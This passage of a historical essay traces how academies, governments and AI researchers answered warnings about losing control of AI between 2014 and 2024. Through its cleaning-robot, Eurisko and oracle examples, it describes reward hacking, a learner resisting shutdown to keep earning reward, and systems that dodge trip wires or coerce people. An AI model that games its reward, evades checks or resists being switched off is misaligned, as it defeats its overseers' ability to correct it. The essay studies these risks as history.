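In 2018 the Society returned to the warning, this time treating it as a kind of story. Questions from the public discussions had led it to set up a project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge on how people portray AI. More than 150 people took part in four workshops. Price and Russell, who both took the danger seriously, spoke at one of them.

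The Royal Society published the results as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It listed the idea that AI might enslave or destroy humanity among the "extreme fears" found in fiction and non-fiction, alongside extreme hopes such as an end to ageing. It also argued that "false fears" could distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions and threats to privacy, and could lead governments to over-regulate. The Society announced the work in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which called for more varied portrayals of AI to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology".

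The team did not examine whether the fear of losing control was unfounded. It wrote that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all", but those timescales have quite different implications, since many people now alive will still be alive in a few decades. It also quoted the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek as an example of grand hopes. The quotation ended with the line that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and left out the next sentence, which warns that it might also be the last.

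The same publication contains a good argument on the other side. Participants in a workshop on earlier technologies discussed nuclear power, where pictures of mushroom clouds had shaped public opinion. Some thought the fear had been partly helpful because it led engineers to make safety part of their working culture. The team concluded that even stories of extreme fear can do good if they get people to think about safety early.

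### Prudence or avoidance

An academy takes little risk in hosting a speaker, because it can print a disclaimer and any mistakes are the speaker's own. Official advice has to pass a working group, reviewers and a council, and ministers may act on it. In 2017 the British government could act on advice about master's courses, immigration rules and access to public data. It is not obvious what the Society could have recommended on superintelligence, beyond funding some research.

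British scientists also had reason to be careful about large claims. The working group recalled the Lighthill report of 1973, commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, which found that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Funding fell afterwards. An academy that predicted superintelligent machines, even as a danger, might have started another cycle of high expectations, disappointment and funding cuts.

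Distance in time alone is a weaker reason for making no recommendation, because academies give advice on climate change, whose worst effects are also decades away. The Society's own 2018 project used climate change as a comparison for AI. The main difference between the two is the evidence. Climate scientists have long records of measurements and models they can test against them. In 2017, the evidence on superintelligence consisted of philosophical arguments, some small examples of machines pursuing the wrong goal, and polls of experts who disagreed by decades. A scientific academy could reasonably decide that this was too little to support a recommendation.

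The Society's 2015 conference report had raised the question of existential threats, and the working group included people who knew the subject well. The group could have used one page to set out the argument, explain why it thought the argument premature, and describe what evidence would change its mind. Without such a page, a reader can't tell whether the group considered the warning and rejected it, put it off, or never discussed it.

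The emphasis on public confidence may help explain the omission. The working group recommended several lines of research partly because they would affect the "social acceptability" of machine learning. Topics chosen for that reason tend to be ones where progress can reassure people, whereas research on controlling a superintelligence draws attention to a danger most people had not been thinking about.

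Commercial interest is a less convincing explanation. By April 2017 four of the fourteen members worked for DeepMind, Uber or Amazon, and DeepMind later supported the Society's public lectures on AI. But DeepMind's founders took the warning more seriously than most of the field did. Khatchadourian reports that they sold the company to Google on the condition that an ethics board would oversee the work as it came closer to true AI.

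On balance, the Royal Society's choice of time horizon was prudent, but it avoided explaining what that horizon excluded. Bostrom had partly expected this in 2015, when Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars. He said he was afraid that interest would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but added that it might be useful to build bridges to the people working on those problems.

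## Researchers who rejected the warning and the official reports of 2016

Between 2014 and 2016, many AI researchers said publicly that the warning was wrong, premature or harmful. Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Because the two sides argued on blogs and in newspapers instead of peer-reviewed journals, each mostly encountered a caricature of the other's position. The researchers' best arguments are in interviews, magazine columns and letters to the government.

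### Whether it was too early to study the problem

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Andrew Ng, whom Khatchadourian quotes without naming, said he did not worry about it for the same reason he did not worry about "overpopulation on Mars". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, expected nothing "remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years, but thought most computer scientists would accept that it could happen in a million years. He therefore considered the rate of progress the real question, and he wanted evidence about it. Ng and Etzioni had both sat on the 2009 panel.

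The argument that early work would be useless is stronger than the objection that the danger is distant, since people plan for distant things such as pensions and nuclear waste. Decades earlier, Etzioni had written a short paper on the philosophical problems and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. Someone designing housing for a crowded Mars today doesn't know what the builders will use or who will live there, so most of the design will be wasted. Similarly, in 2015 nobody knew what a human-level machine would look like inside.

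Some researchers answered that their field was bad at predicting how long advances would take. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of a picture was among the hardest tasks for a machine and would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "People shopping at an outdoor market". Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand the pictures.

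Tom Mitchell, another member of the 2009 panel, explained why it was hard to estimate how far researchers were from copying the brain. If the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks that evolution added one at a time, they were nowhere near. If it runs on something like twenty-three general mechanisms that work well together, they might be fairly close. Machines had become good at vision without a million tricks, which favoured the second possibility. McAllester, who had led the panel's work on control, would not say he was 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years, because "that feels like hubris to me."

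Bostrom answered that working out how to control a superintelligence might take longer than building one. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. They expect an owl egg to be hard to find, so they decide to look for one before learning how to tame owls.

None of this shows that early work would be useful. The best evidence for that was the research already under way. In a 2016 letter to the White House, excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Bostrom listed four research topics that he called "shovel ready". One was how to interrupt a learning program. A program that learns to maximise its future reward may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it earns nothing while it is off. Bostrom's institute had already made some progress on this with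 DeepMind, using ordinary learning algorithms. It was still unclear whether results about the algorithms of 2016 would apply to much more capable machines.

Later progress undercut the claims that advanced AI was far off. Etzioni's ten years ended in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose systems that could converse, translate and write programs. Feigenbaum's "eons" was a serious misjudgement. The argument that early research would be of little use held up better, because nobody in 2015 had described the language models that arrived a few years later. Even so, some of the early topics applied to those models, especially the tendency of a learning system to earn its reward in ways its designers did not intend.

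### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

Samuel told Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no will. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar argument in 2016, when he wrote to the White House that fears of rogue AI assume machines can acquire "a will and consciousness". His version of the argument is weak because the warning does not require machines to be conscious, as Bostrom had explained years before.

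A stronger version of the argument does not depend on consciousness. People want power partly because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it. A machine has no such history, only the aims its builders give it. A chess program can play far better than any person without seeking power. If intelligence and ambition are separate, engineers can make machines more intelligent without making them ambitious. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis supports part of this, since it allows a very intelligent machine to have a modest goal.

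Bostrom replied that power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without wanting it for its own sake. Khatchadourian illustrates this with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it chose a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them cannon fodder, and won a national tournament. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was only maximising a score, without will or cruelty. Its example shows that such a program can produce ruthless plans, but it never acted outside the game, so it is not evidence that a program would apply such plans to the world.

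Some people hoped to avoid the problem by building an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Bostrom doubted this would be safer, because a machine might have to act to find an answer. In his example, somebody asks whether a DeLorean could be converted into a time machine, and the machine uses a police computer to impound a DeLorean for testing.

The dispute therefore depends on what people choose to build. Bostrom's reasoning applies to a system that pursues an open-ended goal by any means available, and much less to one that does a limited task and stops. Even a person who expects superintelligence next year can hold this objection. But by 2026 companies were selling AI agents that worked towards a goal for hours or days, which made it harder to believe that builders would build only oracles. However, an agent that works for days on an assigned task does not necessarily have lasting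 goals of its own.

### Whether alarm does harm

Khatchadourian reported that Etzioni called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". In 2016 Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows about superintelligence, which started a dispute over what they thought. The complaint that Bostrom's book was a distraction is understandable, because a newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about a biased program that helps a judge set bail, and the bail program is already affecting people.

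Researchers also worried about a backlash against their field. Horvitz had asked in 2014 whether premature anxiety might slow or shut down beneficial research. Sven Koenig, writing to the White House for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said that people who overestimate AI could use it carelessly, be disappointed when it fails, and come to oppose research. The concern had spread beyond the field by June 2016, when Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future*, urged policymakers not to hold back AI.

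Those who gave the warning replied that they wanted more research, not less. The Future of Life Institute argued that civilisation is in a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and that the way to win is to help that wisdom grow faster by funding AI safety research.

By 2016 the alarm had not visibly reduced the field's funding, and it had diverted very little money. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. The Puerto Rico grants came to about $7 million, well under 1 per cent of either figure, and most of them paid for work on problems that existing systems also had. Whether the alarm diverted attention is harder to measure, though Krakovna's complaint about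 the press coverage of the open letter suggests that it did.

This objection depends partly on timing, because work on controlling superintelligent machines is a diversion if they are centuries away but not if they are ten years away. Someone who expects them soon can still worry that this work will draw attention away from the people existing systems already harm.

### Whether the belief is religious

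Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, did not see the disagreement as a debate about technology. "This is not an honest conversation," he told Khatchadourian. He thought people were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human and dramatising their beliefs with a story about the end of days. He did not want to criticise other people's religions.

The comparison with religion is more than an insult. Transhumanists hoped for eternal life and awaited the singularity, and some of them thought that a small group of people who understood what was coming might save everyone else. Bostrom's arithmetic also resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God, however doubtful God's existence may be. Bostrom imagined a future with trillions of happy digital minds and gave it a 1 per cent chance. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction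 by a billionth of a billionth of 1 per cent would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. With stakes that large, almost no counter-evidence could make work on the risk seem a waste of time, which gives scientists good reason to distrust the belief behind it.

But Lanier was explaining why people believe the warning, which does not settle whether it is true. Progress in AI could not refute him, because a religious belief about the future can still turn out to be correct. His explanation also doesn't fit everybody who gave the warning. Wiener had not expected his machines to bring paradise, and Russell's argument about badly specified objectives doesn't rely on trillions of future minds. Russell told Khatchadourian that Bostrom and others had listed problems that might arise, and "no one has proved why those are not real". Etzioni, asking for evidence, put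 the burden of proof on those giving the warning. Neither demand is quite fair, since nobody can prove that a machine which doesn't exist will be safe or produce data on how it went wrong.

### Dietterich and Horvitz look for a middle position

Soon after signing the open letter of January 2015, Dietterich, AAAI's president, and Horvitz, a former president, published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) as a guest post on a computing research blog. In October they set out their position in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), a signed opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine ACM members receive.

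They doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen, for much the same reason as Selman, and their objection did not depend on timing either. An explosion, they wrote, "runs counter to our current understandings" of how much harder learning and reasoning problems become as they grow. They conceded that nobody had studied the question formally and that a self-improving machine might still make "significant jumps" in ability.

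They then argued that people could lose control of an AI system even if it was not superintelligent. An autonomous system that runs a large part of the financial markets, a store of weapons or a device for making biological molecules could be very dangerous without careful human oversight, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent". Wiener had made the same point in 1960.

Dietterich and Horvitz asked colleagues to concentrate on five nearer kinds of risk:

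- Bugs: errors in the software, including the problem of guaranteeing that a system which has learned from data will behave properly in a situation it has not met before.
- Cyberattacks: intruders could, for example, tamper with the data from which a system learns.
- The Sorcerer's Apprentice: a system carries out an instruction literally. A passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
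- Shared autonomy: control passes between a machine and a person who has not been paying attention, as in some airline accidents after pilots took over from the autopilot.
- Social and economic effects: automation may widen the gap between what an economy produces and what typical workers earn.

They used The Sorcerer's Apprentice to connect this list to the larger warning, writing that many stories of superintelligence out of control are "variations on this theme". They proposed a system that reasons about what people intend and stops to "ask for directions" when it should. This would help with the car, which goes wrong because it misunderstands the passenger, but not with the machine in Bostrom's book, which understands what people meant but has a different goal.

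They judged loss of control to be a small and distant risk, but wanted computer scientists to study it and to develop safety practices if it proved significant. They did not say how to tell whether it was significant. Still, these two leaders of the field went further than the 2009 panel by writing in their profession's main magazine that it was a mistake to rule the subject out.

### The Stanford study and its horizon of 2030

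Early in 2014, Horvitz proposed to Stanford University a hundred-year study of AI, with a new panel reporting every five years. GeekWire reported that he and his wife, Mary, paid for the endowment. In the plan he wrote that year, Horvitz traced the study's roots to the 2009 AAAI panel and listed eighteen possible topics, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether this could happen, how it might come about, and what research would help people understand it.

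The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Four of the seven members of the study's standing committee had sat on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Mitchell, Alan Mackworth and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee. The committee recruited a seventeen-member panel, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, to write the report. Its members included Etzioni, Parkes and Tambe, who had also sat on the 2009 panel.

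The committee had asked for an account of how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that they had expected several years to plan the first report, but AI was entering daily life too quickly for that. A city gave them a setting where many technologies would meet, and the report was limited to North America because the panel had no time to cover the rest of the world. The panel looked at eight areas, such as transport, healthcare and policing, and left out military uses.

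The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to do so soon. It also warned that fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe. GeekWire contrasted the finding with the worries of Hawking and Musk, but the two were compatible, since neither Bostrom's book nor the open letter had called the threat imminent. Russell agreed with the panel's sentence about an imminent threat, according to gotcha!, a website that carried reactions to the report, though he questioned whether the panel's outlook was too optimistic.

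In the overview, the panel made a much bolder claim, writing that, in contrast to the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably ...". A fifteen-year forecast can't support a claim about what is possible at all. The claim also sits uneasily with the panel's own description, a few pages later, of intelligence as a spectrum that gives the human brain no special status, on which a brain differs from a pocket calculator in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. If so, it is hard to see why the spectrum should stop just above people. Perhaps the panel meant only the robots of the films. Tegmark, in the same article on gotcha!, called the claim controversial and said that some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic.

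Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel gave little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. But an assessment should establish which views are excessive, and the panel seems to have decided this beforehand. It left Horvitz's questions about loss of control, along with everything after 2030, to later panels.

The panel's main evidence against a near threat was that each AI system was good at only one kind of task, and that each application took years of specialised work. This was true in 2016. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction", pointing out that a program that drives a car cannot fold the laundry. Within a few years, a single language model could translate, tutor, write programs and answer legal questions. Such models spread much faster than self-driving cars, which the panel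 had expected to be widespread soon. The panel's forecast that techniques would improve gradually is harder to judge, because language models grew out of existing methods but their abilities surprised most of the field.

### The White House report

The US government's report came out on 12 October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies, produced it after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

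AAAI's response, which Stephen Smith sent on its behalf, was the closest the association had come to taking a position of its own. It rejected Bostrom's warning, telling the government that most AI researchers "are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as Bostrom and prominent people from other disciplines had presented it. The extracts on MIRI's page also show AAAI calling safety research urgent. In a warning close to Wiener's, it worried that machines make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can monitor. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of these decisions in some settings so that people could keep control.

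The National Science and Technology Council described the larger warning fairly. It explained the intelligence explosion and acknowledged that the result could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", for three reasons:

1. General AI, which the council defined as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The council took this to be the consensus of experts in the private sector.
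2. The right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified.
3. The best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on the longer term.

A covering letter from the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called human-level machines "very unlikely" in the next twenty years, or before late 2036. That forecast was firmer than the evidence for it. The council cited a survey in which half the researchers thought such machines at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, and anyone who believed that could hardly think them very unlikely by 2036. The council did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and the twenty years are not over, but progress since then has made "very unlikely" look badly overconfident.

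The council's claim that both sides would want the same policies could have ended the quarrel, because nobody would then have had to decide who was right. In 2016 the claim was largely true. The council discussed a list of safety problems from researchers at Google and elsewhere, including a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it never sees a mess. Both Bostrom and a builder of household robots would have wanted that problem solved. But the council made the claim in one sentence, without comparing the two sides' policies, which might have differed. For instance, it asked companies to keep the government informed about their progress, while a government that took the fears seriously might have required them to. The agreement also lasts only while dangerous machines are far away, so this reason depends on the forecast too.

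Reactions differed among people who took the warning seriously. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended research on long-term risks. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council for reporting that many people compared AI to mobile computing. He thought the appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that the council's staff knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

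In an interview that MIRI quotes, President Obama said it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If general intelligence came in three or five decades, he said, future generations would see it coming and "figure it out". The council recommended such monitoring and asked researchers what the milestones should be. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models passed that milestone in the early 2020s. The council had recommended that officials report such events to senior members of the administration, but had not decided what the administration should do next.

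## From transhumanist circles to machine-learning laboratories, 2016 to 2024

The safety problems that the White House's council discussed in October 2016 came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which six researchers had posted online in June. The paper dealt with "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results when people give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. Three of the researchers worked for Google and one for OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. The others were at Stanford and Berkeley. The paper let researchers work on the problem that Wiener and Bostrom had described even if they did not believe that machines might end humanity.

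### The robot that closes its eyes

The running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want a clean office, but they can only reward what the robot can measure, so they reward it for not seeing any mess. Suppose it earns one point for each minute in which it sees no mess, and the office has ten messes that take five minutes each to clean. In an eight-hour day, a robot that cleans the office first earns nothing for 50 minutes and then 430 points, while one that closes its eyes on arrival earns 480.

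In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward. With enough practice, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may well learn to close its eyes. It needs no ill will to do so, because closing its eyes earns the reward. Amodei and colleagues called this "reward hacking".

The obvious fixes mostly still let the robot earn rewards without making the office cleaner. If the designers cap the number of points, the robot can still earn the maximum by closing its eyes. If they reward it for each mess cleaned, it can make messes to clean, like the vacuum cleaner in the Puerto Rico research agenda. If they notice that good cleaners use more bleach and reward bleach use, it can pour bleach down the drain. In theory a correct reward always exists, even for a robot that sees only part of the office, but it is often too complicated to use. Amodei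 and colleagues listed ten partial defences. One was a second program that looks for cases that the robot rates as high reward but a person would not. Another was the "trip wire", a loophole that engineers leave open on purpose so that they notice when the robot uses it.

They used the same robot for four other problems:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Oversight: it should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, though nobody has time to check every decision.
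- Exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Unfamiliar settings: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The office-cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has only one thing in common with the AI in Bostrom's argument, a wrong goal. It is not clever, and anyone in the office can switch it off. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that nobody needed to invoke, and thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They listed Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and credited them with studying several of the same problems "at a more philosophical level".

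This was friendly boundary work, and the two groups overlapped. Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote the paper, also spent a period at Bostrom's institute, according to Ough. The paper also includes some of the older worries. It says that if a person hands out the reward, a system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it, and that a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious damage.

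AI researchers had long complained that the warning gave them nothing to study, and now they could run experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues suggested a simulated room in which a program moves a block among vases, arranged differently each time, to test whether it learns to leave the vases alone without being told to. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. The paper's cleaning robot reappears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), where it blinds itself by knocking a towel over its own head.

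In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They thought this was partly because most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain, and partly because the link with science fiction had put academics off. They welcomed the overlap with present-day problems but warned that a technique that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones could give people "a false sense of security". For instance, a second sensor will catch a robot with its eyes closed only until the robot learns to fool both sensors.

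### Centres, company teams and workshops

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. One of its main ideas was to stop writing down the machine's goal. In "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", the machine succeeds only if a person's goal is met, but only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off, because if they try to, that is evidence that it has misunderstood them. This answers Bostrom's point about machines that try to stay switched on, but only while the machine remains unsure and takes people's behaviour as a good guide to what they want.

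Cambridge used £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a sister to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The new centre covered AI in general, so a philosopher or lawyer could work there without studying extinction.

Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI offered safety researchers more computing power, money and prestige than universities could, and at first they also offered freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the company's commercial side. From about 2022, as the companies turned their research into products, they restricted what employees could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering.

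The best-known result of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and Jan Leike, another former member of Bostrom's institute, helped to create. People compare pairs of answers from a model. A second program learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the model trains to produce answers that the program scores highly. The method deals with the oversight problem, since the second program can score millions of answers that no person has time to read. It also gives the model a new reward to hack, because an answer can score well without being good. Ough writes that the method now underlies every major large language model. Safety research therefore helped to make chatbots good enough to sell, which someone worried about the speed of AI progress might well regret.

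AI safety had no conference of its own, but *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) reported that workshops and panels on it had become regular events at NeurIPS and ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences, and at AAAI's annual conference. The paper still named extinction as the risk that distinguished AI safety from other socially minded branches of AI research. Outsiders evidently knew that this risk motivated the researchers, even when the technical papers did not mention it.

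Acceptance at conferences did not immediately bring the work respect. David Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Lanier had made the same comparison in 2015.

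### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held the sequel to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Winners of the Musk-funded grants first discussed their progress at a two-day workshop. More than 100 people then attended the main conference, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. CSER (2017) reported that Rees, Price and Tallinn gave talks or sat on panels. The Future of Humanity Institute sent philosophers and technical researchers. Bostrom spoke about how openness in AI development affects the risks, and Owain Evans presented work on how a program can learn what people want when they are ignorant or inconsistent.

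The conference produced 23 principles for AI. Participants drafted them in small groups and then debated them together, and a principle needed 90 per cent agreement to be adopted, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles*. The last principle was that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Other long-term principles were that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there was no consensus on them, and should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another called for strict controls on systems designed to improve themselves.

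The open letter of 2015 had not contained the words "superintelligence" or "risk", so the principles were a real change in what researchers would sign. But sceptics could still accept the wording. Somebody who expects no impact can agree to proportionate planning, and somebody who thinks an intelligence explosion impossible can agree that one should be controlled. The 90 per cent figure also came only from people who had accepted an invitation to discuss "beneficial AI". Afterwards 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics signed the principles, along with 3,923 other people. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit any academy or professional society to the principles.

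### Who paid

Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, helped start it in 2009 with Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, by asking people to give a tenth of their income to charities that could show results. The movement first focused on disease and poverty in the developing world. Over the next decade, many members came to believe in longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority, and so they began to treat preventing human extinction as a charitable cause.

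The movement's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $5.6 million to Russell's centre in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and became the biggest donor to Bostrom's institute. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, promised large additional sums through his FTX Future Fund. His exchange collapsed that autumn amid fraud, and the fund dissolved.

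Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That is roughly thirty times the total of the Puerto Rico grants. *Building the field of AI safety*, which encourages readers to recruit others to the field, estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025.

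This growth doesn't show that scientists in general had accepted the warning. Transformer reported that US federal agencies had little interest in such research, so most organisations in the field relied on donors who already believed in the danger. Many AI safety researchers therefore did not have to persuade reviewers at a national research council, who may not have shared their assumptions.

### A community with its own habits

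*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five Princeton researchers in the journal *First Monday*, examines how the AI safety field produces and spreads its ideas. Ahmed said in an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who did AI safety work. They then studied four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

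They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned with existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and methods of producing knowledge. The parts of this community support one another. For example, a computer science student may join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the community, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the community's forums. Members also work in universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach governments by several routes that look independent. In the interview, Ahmed added that most recruits had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they often posted research on forums without peer review because they felt the work was urgent.

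The study is good evidence about how this community works, but it can't show how much of AI safety research the community accounts for, because a search that starts from a fund run by effective altruists will mostly find effective altruists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and selected 383 papers. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", which includes machines that resist correction. Their method had the opposite bias, because they searched for the word "robust", which brings in a great deal of ordinary engineering, and left out the forums where the community in the first study publishes.

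Ahmed was also critical of her subject, and told Overthink that institutions had fallen for "hype". Her findings do not depend on that judgement. Close friendships, shared reading and common funders are normal in a young science and would look much the same whether its central belief was right or wrong, but they do make errors harder to catch. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on her study to raise concerns about "monoculture" and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It recommends that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

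The researchers had practical reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023, Krueger had collected less flattering reasons, including that people did not know how to write machine-learning papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Unlike the transhumanists on their mailing list in the 1990s, some of these researchers could have published in the main venues but preferred to post on a forum.

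### Whether nearer problems swallowed the longer-term ones

Bostrom feared in 2015 that nearer problems would displace longer-term ones, and this partly happened in the technical literature. The agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed did not discuss existential risk at length, and an engineer who had never heard of it could have understood most of the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample.

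By 2023, though, other scholars were complaining of the reverse. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson 2023), published in *Science*, said that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models. The companies may have had other reasons for the cuts, so this does not prove that safety work displaced work on existing harms, but it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's fear.

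The result was closer to the bridge-building he had mentioned as a possible benefit. The cleaning robot gave people with long-term worries and people with ordinary engineering problems something to work on together, while the first group kept its own donors, forums and reasons. There was little similar cooperation with researchers who study discrimination and other social harms of AI. *Mind the Gap!* found that safety and ethics research were still largely separate in 2025.

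### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's institute shut on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The university gave no specific reason in public. It said it regularly considers how best to organise its research and "recognises the Institute's important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

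Ough's history is the fullest account, but it is sympathetic to the institute and relies mainly on people who worked there. The head of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and the university answered detailed questions by repeating its statement.

In late 2020, the university stopped the institute from hiring. Staff said there was also a freeze on fundraising, and believed the university wanted to throttle their work. They had long resented the paperwork. Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, wrote that it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

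Others blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his August 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Either before or after that resignation, the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said this was badly received.

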